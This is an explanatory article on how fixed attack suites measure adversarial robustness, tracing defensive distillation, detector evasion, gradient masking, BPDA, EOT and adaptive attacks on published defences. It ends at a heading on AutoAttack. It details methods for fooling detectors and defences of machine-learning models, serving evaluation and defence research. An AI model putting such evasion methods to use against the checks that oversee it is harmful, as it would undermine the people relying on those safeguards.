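# Fixed Attack Suites for Measuring Adversarial Robustness, and How Adaptive Attacks Make Them Stale

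## What a robustness score measures

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct or permitted answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. Research on it grew quickly after 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that tiny changes to an image could make a deep neural network mislabel it. Most early cases involved image classifiers. Later cases involved language models, where the attacker writes text that draws out forbidden answers or diverts the model from its task.

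To score a model, or a defence added to one, researchers usually run a standard collection of attacks, called an attack suite, and count how often the attacks succeed. This is convenient because everyone runs the same attacks and the results fit in one table. But a new attack, often designed against a particular defence, can break that defence on inputs where every attack in the suite failed. A suite is stale when its scores are no longer close to what the best available attack achieves.

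### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input altered, within stated limits, to make a model give a wrong or forbidden output. For example, an attacker might slightly alter a photograph of a cat so that a classifier labels it "dog". In an untargeted attack, the attacker seeks any wrong label, while in a targeted attack the attacker seeks a specific label chosen beforehand.

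The test is meaningless without limits on the attacker, who could otherwise replace the cat with a photograph of a real dog. The threat model sets these limits by stating what the attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, because claims about a defence without one tend to be either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) offers a template for a complete claim, which states an accuracy (such as 90 per cent), a limit on the size of the changes, and how much the attacker knows.

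The most common limit in the image literature is for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 255. The attacker may change each number by at most 8, which is 8/255, or about 0.031, on a scale from 0 to 1. The l-infinity norm of a change is the largest amount by which it moves any single number, so the images within the attacker's reach form the l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 around the original. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image defences, uses this radius for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet. Researchers chose such limits so that the true label should stay the same everywhere inside the ball.

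Few real attackers restrict themselves to l-infinity perturbations, which change each input value by no more than a fixed amount. Someone trying to get a malicious program past a detector needs the program to keep working, but has no reason to care how many bytes change. Carlini and his co-authors acknowledge this but defend the l-infinity threat model because it is precise enough to test, and because a model that fails under such small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones. A high score within the limit, however, is little evidence of robustness to attacks that exceed it.

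A threat model also specifies what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute anything from them. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes black-box attackers who see the model's numerical scores for every possible output from those who see only the final answer. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) adds a grey-box level, where the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameter values.

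A robustness score depends on what the attacker is assumed to know. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) reports that CIFAR-10 classifiers trained on adversarial examples were 46 per cent accurate against the strongest white-box attack tested and 64 per cent accurate against black-box attacks that used images computed on other networks. Both figures are valid, but most academic researchers working on images prefer the white-box one. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows its whole design, because designs leak.

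Researchers agree less about the attacker's budget. The 2026 language-model paper lists the number of queries, computing power and time as ordinary parts of a threat model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner object to artificial caps on computation. They see no gain in robustness if the same attacks break two defences but take ten seconds on one and one second on the other. Nasr and colleagues apply the same reasoning to language models and don't count a defence as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. The objection seems right for computing power, which an attacker can buy, but a limit on queries is different because the service's operator can enforce it.

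### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly under every change the threat model allows. If even one allowed change makes the classifier mislabel a photograph, that photograph counts as a failure.

Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal rare failures that an attacker could find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. An evaluator who runs a million trials has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of seeing a failure, but an attacker chooses changes deliberately and may go straight to one that works.

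Attack success rate is the share of attempts or test cases in which an attack reaches its goal. If a classifier labels every test image correctly before the attack, its accuracy under attack and the attack's success rate add up to 100 per cent. If it already mislabelled some, the two figures may have different denominators, and readers have to check which images the evaluators counted.

For language models, the success rate is usually the only figure available, because an open-ended answer has no single correct label. Evaluators must then decide what counts as success. According to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025), early evaluators searched the answers for fixed strings of words, and later ones mostly asked another language model to judge. The paper cites evidence that such judges are often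 only slightly better than chance. A language model's success rate therefore depends on the judge as well as the attack, which is mostly not a problem in image classification.

### How an attack looks for adversarial examples

The standard attack on image classifiers is projected gradient descent, or PGD, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made popular. It starts somewhere in the ball around the original image $x$ and repeats one step:

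$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sgn}\left(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $x^t$ is the altered image after $t$ steps, $y$ is the correct label, and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, which the attack leaves alone. $L$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct label. Training lowers the loss by changing the parameters; PGD raises it by changing the image. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows, for each of the 3,072 colour values, whether a small increase would push the loss up or down, and how strongly. The function sgn throws away the strength and keeps the direction, so every value moves by the same amount $\alpha$, the step size. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, and the projection $\Pi$ returns the image to the allowed region if the step has left it. (The name says "descent"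 because the method descends on the negative of the loss.)

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that projection onto the l-infinity ball is only clipping. Suppose the attacker may move a colour value of 100 anywhere between 92 and 108. If the attack starts at 103 with a step size of 2, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which is clipped to 108. The attack updates and clips all the other values at the same time, and recomputes the gradient after each step, until the model makes an error or the attacker runs out of steps.

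The search's success can depend on where it starts. Evaluators therefore run the attack several times, each from a random point in the ball, and count the image as broken if any run succeeds. This is still common practice. For example, *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps, a step size of a quarter of the radius, and three random starts.

### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

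An adversarial example found by PGD proves that the model is not robust on that image, since anyone can run the model on the altered image and confirm the error. If PGD finds none, the model may be robust on that image, or the search may have missed an example that exists. Counting every such image as a success for the model therefore makes the accuracy measured under attack an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

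Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe this as an asymmetry. An attacker has to show only one attack that works, while a defender has to show that none exists.

An evaluator could in principle settle whether a model is robust on an image by trying every allowed change. With whole-numbered colour values, however, each of the 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 values inside the ball, which makes about $10^{3780}$ candidate images. Other exact methods avoid trying every image, but they can also take too long. *Reluplex* (2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of networks with ReLU units, the usual kind, is NP-complete, so no known method has a manageable running time in the worst case. Its solver did prove properties of real networks designed for use on aircraft, with 300 ReLU units each. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that exact approaches do not scale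 to networks of the size that matters here. A certificate, a proof that no allowed change alters the model's answer on a given input, can provide a lower bound on robust accuracy, though the bound is often far below the true value.

A weaker search gives a looser upper bound. A poor step size or too few steps will leave adversarial examples undiscovered. Carlini and colleagues found that white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 at this radius generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, but they cite cases that took a million. They advise evaluators to double the number of steps and check whether the success rate rises. This check catches a search that stopped too early, but it can miss one that is stuck. A defence can also cause gradient masking, which makes the gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. PGD then finds fewer of them, so the score rises.

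The best early evidence that PGD measures robustness accurately came from an experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, but allowed that such attacks might miss isolated points with much higher loss. The experiment supports trusting PGD on networks like theirs, but not on networks built differently, as new defences usually are.

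### Three tests that share a name

Papers report robustness "against known attacks" and may mean any of three procedures.

A fixed input set is a collection of attack inputs that are written or computed beforehand and that evaluators run unchanged on every model. One example is a list of 500 jailbreak prompts (texts that get a language model to give answers its developer meant to prevent).

A fixed algorithm suite uses the same attack programs and settings for every model, but the programs compute new inputs for each one. PGD with a given step size, number of steps and number of starts is a suite containing one attack. The best-known example is AutoAttack. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed it as a minimum test for new defences.

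An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or changes based on how a particular defence works. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner also require that the attacker start after the defender has fully specified the defence, and that only the threat model restrict the attack. The attacker may, for example, write a new loss function or work around a component that blocks the gradients.

Fixed algorithms are easy to confuse with adaptive attacks because some, such as PGD, also respond to the model they are attacking. PGD uses the model's gradients, but it follows a rule set before the defence existed. An adaptive attack becomes a fixed algorithm when researchers reuse it on a new defence without asking what needs to change. Tramèr and colleagues found that this was common in defence papers.

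A fixed input set probably goes stale fastest, because its inputs were chosen for working on the models of the day. Nasr and colleagues observe that the stored prompts in common use were effective against some earlier language model when they were published. A developer can also block or train against the inputs one by one, on purpose or by accident, without fixing the weakness that made them work. Doing this with last year's adversarial images helps much less against a fixed algorithm, which will search for new ones in the same ball. A fixed algorithm goes stale when a defence appears that defeats its search method.

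Adaptive attacks avoid both problems but have others. They take skilled labour, and Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate them. Their results are also hard to rank, because defences that faced different attackers were not given the same test. People built fixed suites largely to make that comparison possible.

### An invented example

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 test images correctly, and a suite contains two attacks. Attack A breaks 400 of them. Attack B breaks 380, including 300 that A also breaks.

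Taken singly, A leaves an accuracy of 60 per cent and B leaves 62 per cent. Neither figure describes an attacker who has both and needs only one of them to work on any given image. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, and later Carlini and colleagues, therefore recommend counting image by image, and letting the model keep an image only if it withstands every attack:

$$\text{accuracy under the suite} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} \min_{a} f(a(x))$$

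where $N$ is the number of images, $a$ runs over the attacks, and $f$ is 1 if the model labels the attacked image correctly and 0 if it does not. The suite breaks 400 + 380 − 300 = 480 images. That leaves 520, and the paper reports a robust accuracy of 52 per cent.

The overlap between attacks matters as much as their strength. If all 380 images that B breaks had been among A's 400, adding B would have made no difference, and the suite would have left 60 per cent of the images unbroken. B's own success rate also depends on the order in which the attacks run. To save time, evaluators often run each attack only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues do. Run after A, B breaks 80 of the remaining 600 images, a success rate of 13 per cent, compared with 38 per cent on the full set.

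A year later somebody publishes attack C, which breaks 200 of the 520 remaining images within the same threat model. That leaves 320, so the best known robust accuracy, meaning the lowest that the attacks tried so far have produced, falls from 52 per cent to 32. Nobody has retrained the model, and the adversarial versions of those 200 images were already inside the ball during the original test, so the true robust accuracy was never above 32 per cent and may be lower. Anyone who reruns attacks A and B with the same settings and random starts will get 52 per cent again.

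## 2014 to early 2020: defences judged by a few known attacks

Before 2020 researchers had no agreed set of attacks for testing image classifiers. Whoever proposed a defence also chose the attacks, and in the first few years few attacks existed. The one that needed the least computation was the fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2014. It is roughly PGD with a single step as large as the limit allows. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, changes only a few pixels, but drastically. In each round it picks the pair of pixels whose change most favours the class the attacker wants. Researchers usually reported their defence as robust if it stopped one or two such attacks.

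### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a defence that changes only the way a classifier learns. The last layer of most classifiers is a softmax, which turns the network's raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. Defensive distillation adds a constant $T$, the temperature:

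$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$ and $F_i$ is its probability. An ordinary softmax has $T = 1$, and a higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly over the classes. The defender trains a network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it gives for each training image, such as 60 per cent for "7" and 40 per cent for "1". The defender then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce these soft labels, again at the high temperature, and sets the temperature back to 1 when using it.

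In the reported test, JSMA could alter up to 112 pixels or other input values in an image to make the network assign it to a chosen wrong class. The test used 100 images from each of two collections and targeted all nine wrong classes for each image. On MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, distillation at $T = 100$ cut the attack's success rate from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent. On CIFAR-10 the rate fell from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent. Accuracy on unaltered images dropped by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

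Papernot and his co-authors thought that distillation made the classifier smoother, so that small changes to an image had less effect on its output. As evidence, they reported that the average gradient was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images without distillation. They also showed mathematically that a higher temperature shrinks the softmax's derivatives if the logits stay fixed, and argued that the network's weights would preserve this low sensitivity when the temperature went back to 1.

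But a network trained at $T = 100$ can cancel the division by $T$ by making its logits about 100 times larger, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) pointed out in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They measured a mean total logit size of 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one. Suppose that during training the network learns to prefer the right class to a wrong one by odds of about 150 to 1. This takes a gap of 5 between the two logits at a temperature of 1, and a gap of 500 at a temperature of 100. When the temperature returns to 1, the gap is still 500, so the wrong class gets a probability of about $10^{-217}$. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and usually rounds the gradient to zero as well.

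An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to follow. The adversarial examples remain, however, because dividing all the logits by the same number never changes which of them is largest, so the network gives each image the same label at either temperature.

Carlini and Wagner therefore had the attacker divide the logits by $T$ before the softmax, which restored the gradients. With this and two smaller changes to JSMA, the attack reached its target class on 96.4 per cent of MNIST images against distilled networks, altering 36.4 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86 per cent of images and altered 45 pixels. They acknowledged that the comparison is a little unfair to the defence, because they had tuned the attack for distilled networks, but it gives no sign that distillation helped.

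A month later Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published a more general attack that avoids the softmax altogether. To make the model choose a target class $t$, it minimises

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

The first term is the squared straight-line distance between the altered image $x'$ and the original, known as the l2 distance. The second compares the target's logit with the largest of the other logits and stops rewarding the attack once the target leads by $\kappa$. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms, and the attack searches for a value that works. Logits do not flatten out as probabilities do, so the gradient remains usable when the network is very confident. (PGD with its usual loss kept this weakness, which AutoAttack's designers later tackled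 with another loss.)

This attack and two variants for other distances succeeded against distilled networks on every image Carlini and Wagner tried. The changes were slightly larger than on ordinary networks, with the average l2 distance on MNIST rising from 1.76 to 2.2. Setting $\kappa$ high produces images that the model misclassifies with high confidence, and Carlini and Wagner found that such images, computed on an unprotected network, also fool a distilled one. They did not explain why the fast gradient sign method still failed after they divided the logits by $T$.

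Papernot and colleagues' numbers were correct for the attack they ran, but they wrongly treated tiny gradients as evidence that the classifier had become less sensitive. The gradients were tiny because of rounding.

### Ten ways to detect an attack

Classifying adversarial examples correctly was proving difficult, so several groups tried to detect and reject them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers and considered three kinds of attacker: one who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how the defender trained it but not the resulting parameters.

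Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their authors had believed even against the first attacker, who simply used the stronger attack from 2016. One detector read the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier and caught 99 per cent of the examples made by the fast gradient sign method or JSMA. Against the stronger attack it caught 81 per cent and rejected 28 per cent of ordinary images.

Another detector used principal component analysis, which describes an image as a weighted sum of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the collection. On MNIST, the last patterns had much larger weights in adversarial examples than in normal digits. The detector relied on this difference, but it was an accident of the data. Those patterns mostly describe the border of the image, where normal digits are almost always black and attacks leave faint marks. CIFAR-10 photographs have no such border,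 and the difference disappeared when the method was tried on them.

An attacker who knows about the detector has to fool two systems at once. For detectors that are themselves neural networks, Carlini and Wagner merged the two into a single classifier with one extra class, "adversarial":

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x) + 1) \cdot \max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

Here $Z_F$ denotes the classifier's logits for its $N$ ordinary classes, and $Z_D$ is the detector's score, positive when the detector raises an alarm. If the largest ordinary logit is 8, a detector score of 0.5 gives the extra class a logit of 12, so it wins, while a score of −0.5 gives it 4, so it loses. Any image that makes $G$ choose the attacker's target class therefore also gets past the detector, and the ordinary attack can run on $G$ unchanged. One of these detectors had caught 98 per cent of attacks on MNIST when the attacker was unaware of it.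 The attack on $G$ evaded it every time, with changes to the images only about 10 per cent larger than on an unprotected network.

The detector that was hardest to evade ran the classifier 30 times with randomly chosen units switched off (dropout) and rejected images on which the runs disagreed. Carlini and Wagner first built the disagreement score into $G$ in the same way, but the detector still caught 60 per cent of the examples. The score depends on probabilities that vary over several orders of magnitude, so gradient descent could not balance it against the size of the change. They then sampled several fixed versions of the network, each with different units switched off, and looked for an image that fooled all of them. This worked 98 per cent of the time. The changes needed on CIFAR-10 were about five times larger than before, though people still could not see them.

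An evaluator who stopped after the first attempt would have published a 60 per cent detection rate and could truthfully have called the test adaptive. The same thing happened several times in the next three years.

The study measured how much the attack had to change each image and set no fixed limit on that change, so its results are not robust accuracies in the sense used for CIFAR-10 today. Five of the ten detectors did not increase the change required, three increased it slightly, and two increased it only on simple data. Seven had no public code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them before testing them.

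### Gradient masking at one conference

By early 2018, researchers commonly tested defences with PGD or another multi-step attack. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine papers accepted that year by the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a certificate, although one of them proposed a detection method that was not intended as a defence. They found that seven of the nine relied on gradient masking, and their new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

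Some networks learn to mask their gradients during training. Athalye and his co-authors use the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that the defence's design makes unavoidable, and they distinguish three forms.

- **Shattered gradients** are missing or wrong. Rounding each colour value to a multiple of 10, for example, gives a function that is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few points. Its gradient is zero on the flat parts, so it tells the attacker nothing about where the jumps are.
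- **Stochastic gradients** come from defences that act at random. The gradient computed on one run belongs to that run's random choices, and the next run makes different ones.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients** come from very long computations, such as a defence that feeds an image through a network again and again. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients, multiplies the effects of successive steps. A hundred factors of 0.5 give about $10^{-30}$, and a hundred factors of 1.5 give about $4 \times 10^{17}$.

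Athalye and his co-authors also list five symptoms of masking. A single-step attack should not beat one that takes many steps. A black-box attack should not beat a white-box attack, since a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. With no limit on the change, the attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image entirely. Random sampling inside the ball should not find adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed, and a larger ball should give a higher success rate. They warn that the list may not cover every case, so a defence that passes all five checks could still have masking.

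| Defence | Images | Form of masking | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | shattered | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | vanishing or exploding | 9% |
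| Defense-GAN | MNIST | vanishing or exploding | 55% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none found | 15% |

The nine defences cannot be ranked by these figures, because the image collections and the permitted changes differ. Cascade adversarial training, for instance, was tested at only half the usual CIFAR-10 radius. Some defences were also combined with adversarial training, and for those the table gives the result for the defence alone.

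### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Athalye and his co-authors dealt with shattered gradients using a method they called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. A forward pass through a neural network computes the loss from the image. Backpropagation then works backwards from the loss to find how much each colour value in the image affects the loss. A component with no usable slope blocks this backward pass, so BPDA keeps the component in the forward pass but replaces it with a similar, smoother function in the backward pass.

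The simplest case is a defence that cleans up the image before classifying it, for example with JPEG compression. The cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, so the attacker can ignore the cleaning step when computing the gradient, and use the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image as the gradient for the original. This gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but good enough over many steps.

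Thermometer encoding needs a better substitute. It replaces each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, because 0.66 exceeds the first six thresholds (0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.6). Moving the value to 0.67 changes nothing, and moving it to 0.71 flips a digit all at once. The substitute for digit $k$ of $l$ is

$$\hat{\tau}(x)_k = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1)$$

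For 0.66 this gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.06, followed by four zeros. The first six numbers rise by the same amount as the colour value, so the substitute has a slope of 1 for those six digits and 0 for the other four.

One step of the attack then runs as follows.

1. Encode the current image with the real thermometer encoding, run the real classifier on it and compute the loss.
2. Work backwards through the classifier to find how the loss depends on each digit of each encoded colour value.
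3. For each colour value, add up these effects over the digits where the substitute has slope 1.
4. Use the totals as the gradient for an ordinary PGD step.

An attack that also used the substitute on the forward pass would target a different classifier. Athalye and his co-authors tried this on two of the defences. It was ineffective against one and many times weaker against the other.

The original evaluation of the defence included an attack designed for the encoded inputs, which left an accuracy of 50 per cent at the usual radius of 0.031. BPDA left 1 per cent at half that radius and 0 per cent at the full radius. Adversarial training with the original attack raised the reported accuracy to 80 per cent. Athalye and his co-authors reproduced that figure with the same attack, then got 30 per cent with BPDA. Because the encoded network had learned to withstand a weak attack, it was less robust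 than a network adversarially trained without the encoding, which kept 47 per cent.

The original paper already showed one of the symptoms. Adversarial images computed on another network lowered the accuracy to 67 per cent, while the white-box attack left it at 80 per cent.

### Expectation over transformation

For defences that act at random, the attacker needs an image that fools the classifier whatever random choices it makes. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye and others had developed in 2017 for making adversarial objects that work from many viewpoints, looks for an image that does so on average. If $t$ is a random transformation and $f$ the function that the attacker wants to raise or lower, then

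$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients. At each step the attacker draws $n$ new transformations, computes a gradient for each, and uses the average to update the image.

One of the nine defences enlarged each ImageNet photograph from 299 pixels square to a random size of up to 330, then placed it at a random position in a frame of 331. There are 12,528 combinations of size and position. To account for the randomisation, its designers optimised each attack image against a small set of these combinations at once, which left the classifier correct on 32.8 per cent of the images it had originally got right. They dismissed an attack on many more combinations as computationally impossible.

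At each step, EOT uses a small fresh sample of the 12,528 combinations instead of trying them all. Each sample gives roughly the right direction for changing the image, and the errors largely cancel over many steps. The original attack reused the same few combinations, so its images were tuned to those and often failed to fool the classifier on others. With EOT, accuracy fell from 32.8 per cent to 0. Athalye and his co-authors counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, which guarded against success by chance.

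The two methods also work together. Some of the ImageNet input transformations were both random and non-differentiable, so the attack averaged BPDA gradients over random draws. The best versions of the defence had a reported accuracy of over 60 per cent, which the combined attack reduced to zero.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN use a generative model, a network that has learned what normal images look like, to make each input more like a normal image before classifying it. The PixelDefend paper had dismissed attacks on the whole pipeline on the grounds that the pipeline was too hard to differentiate and an attack would take too much computation. The BPDA attack skipped the generative step when computing gradients, and reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from the claimed 46 per cent to 9 per cent.

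Athalye and his co-authors only partly broke Defense-GAN. They found adversarial examples among the images that its generative model could produce, which a perfect version of the defence would pass on unchanged. The real version replaces each input with a generated image found by an imperfect search, and the search often changed these examples enough to spoil them. They also tried BPDA, which succeeded on only 45 per cent of images. It's unclear how much of the remaining 55 per cent is robustness, since a flaw in the defence's search protected those images, and a better attack might get round it.

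### Why adversarial training survived

Adversarial training, in the version by Mądry and colleagues, looks for parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is a search for the allowed change $\delta$ that most increases the classifier's loss, and PGD carries out this search on every batch of training images. The outer part adjusts the parameters so that the classifier labels these altered images correctly. The trained model is an ordinary network, with no rounding step, random choices or long loop that an attacker would need BPDA or EOT to get round.

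A network trained against PGD could still learn to make PGD fail without becoming robust. This had happened with single-step versions of adversarial training, which need less computation. But Mądry and his co-authors had checked for every symptom on the list, and Athalye and his co-authors found no sign of masking. Their attacks left 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, in line with the 46 per cent the original paper had reported.

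The defence's claim held up, although the defence still failed on more than half of the images. Athalye and colleagues add that it was hard to apply to ImageNet, and that training against l-infinity changes gives only limited protection against changes measured in other ways.

Cascade adversarial training also survived, but only because its reported accuracy was already too low for anyone to reduce it much. The original paper tested the defence with a strong attack and reported 16 per cent accuracy at half the usual radius, where Mądry's method keeps over 70 per cent. Whether a published figure survives depends on how well the defence was tested, so even a weak defence can pass if its figure is accurate.

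### The guidelines of 2019

In February 2019 nine researchers from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen published *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of common guidelines. The group, which included Carlini, Athalye, Papernot, Mądry and Goodfellow, had experience both proposing defences and breaking them. They observed that most papers proposing defences were quickly shown to be wrong, and blamed much of this on how difficult it is to evaluate security. They wrote the guidelines for reviewers and readers as well as authors, and kept the document in a public repository so that others could add to it.

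Much of the advice covered basics, such as stating a threat model and running attacks until they converge, but it also included testing with adaptive attacks. Athalye and colleagues had compared a final adaptive attack to the test data that researchers in ordinary machine learning hold back until the model is finished. If the defender changes the defence after seeing the result, the attacker has to start again with the new version.

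Testing practice did improve. According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by early 2020. Code also became easier to get. In 2018, four of the nine ICLR defences had complete public code, and in 2020 Tramèr and colleagues could get the code for every defence they studied.

### Thirteen defences that had mostly passed adaptive tests

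Tramèr and his co-authors then tested whether these better-tested defences were robust. They chose thirteen from recent meetings of three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS), and their attacks lowered the accuracy of every one below its published figure. In most cases the defended classifier did no better than an undefended baseline. They sent their results to the researchers who had proposed each defence. All but one replied, and everyone who replied accepted that the attacks worked.

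In "On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses", Tramèr et al. broke all thirteen defences they examined. This result does not estimate how often published defences fail, since they picked papers that illustrated different ideas. But they fixed the selection before they knew the results and reported every case.

The successful attacks needed no new techniques. BPDA, EOT and the other tools were already in the literature, and the attacks were simpler than those tried in the defence papers, which had often reused an older adaptive attack unchanged. The table groups the defences by what the successful attacks had to get right, and several defences appear more than once.

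| What the new attack did | Defences |
|---|---|
| Attacked the whole defence, or something close to it | k-Winners Take All, Sparse Fourier Transform, Error Correcting Codes, Temporal Dependency, Mixup Inference, ME-Net, Weakness into a Strength |
| Aimed at the parts that mattered | Generative Classifiers, Sparse Fourier Transform, Error Correcting Codes, EMPIR, ME-Net, Weakness into a Strength |
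| Chose an easier objective | The Odds are Odd, Generative Classifiers, Rethinking Cross Entropy, Temporal Dependency, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, Weakness into a Strength |
| Used a loss that matches success | The Odds are Odd, Temporal Dependency, ME-Net, Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, Weakness into a Strength |
| Changed the search method or its settings | k-Winners Take All, Rethinking Cross Entropy, Ensemble Diversity, EMPIR, Temporal Dependency |

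k-Winners Take All set out to mask gradients, two years after the ICLR study. In each layer it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Take an invented layer with four values, 5.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 1.0, and let $k$ be 2. The layer passes on 5.0, 3.1, 0 and 0. Now a tiny change to the image moves the second value to 3.05 and the third to 3.06. The layer passes on 5.0, 0, 3.06 and 0, and every later layer receives something quite different. The gradient at the first image describes what happens while the first two values stay on top. It contains no information about the switch, which is just beyond the next small step, and a real network has thousands of such switches.

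PGD can't find a useful direction on a surface this jagged. But the masking blocks only attacks that need the gradient at a single point. An attacker can also read the model's scores at many nearby images and estimate which direction raises the loss overall. If the loss averages 2.0 after small random moves in one direction and 1.6 after moves in the opposite direction, the first direction is better, however jagged the surface is in between. Black-box attacks of this type had existed for years. An attacker with white-box access can use them too, and Tramèr and his co-authors found that they sometimes work better than gradient-based attacks.

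The second case concerns the loss. *The Odds are Odd* was a detector that adds random noise to an image and checks whether the logits shift in a way typical of adversarial examples. To beat a detector, the attacker has to satisfy two conditions, and a natural idea is to add up a penalty for each. Say $m$ is negative when the classifier is wrong, $d$ is negative when the detector stays silent, and the attack minimises $m + d$. Consider two invented candidates:

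| Candidate | $m$ | $d$ | $m + d$ | Larger of the two | Attack succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −10 | 2 | −8 | 2 | no, the detector catches it |
| B | −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 | yes |

Minimising the sum selects A, which fails. More steps and random starts would not help, because A does have the smaller sum. Minimising the larger of the two numbers selects B. Tramèr et al. call a loss consistent if a better value always means a stronger attack. They found inconsistent losses in many of the original evaluations. This fault differs from gradient masking, because even a perfect search would miss the adversarial examples.

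For many detectors, they avoided the balancing problem. They altered the cat photograph until its values in one of the network's inner layers matched those of a normal image from another class, such as a dog. The later layers then process the cat as if it were a dog, so a detector that relies on those layers has little to detect. Other researchers had published this method in 2016.

Several of the thirteen papers claimed that their defence worked even better when combined with adversarial training. Tramèr and his co-authors found that many of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the attack used in training missed adversarial examples and the network therefore didn't learn to resist them. Thermometer encoding had the same problem in 2018.

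No single attack would have broken all thirteen defences, which is why Tramèr and his co-authors doubt that anyone can automate adaptive attacks. Readers of a new paper could no longer tell a good evaluation from a bad one by its claim that the defence had withstood an adaptive attack. Checking that claim took an expert willing to attack the defence again from scratch.

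## 2020: how AutoAttack is built and what it found

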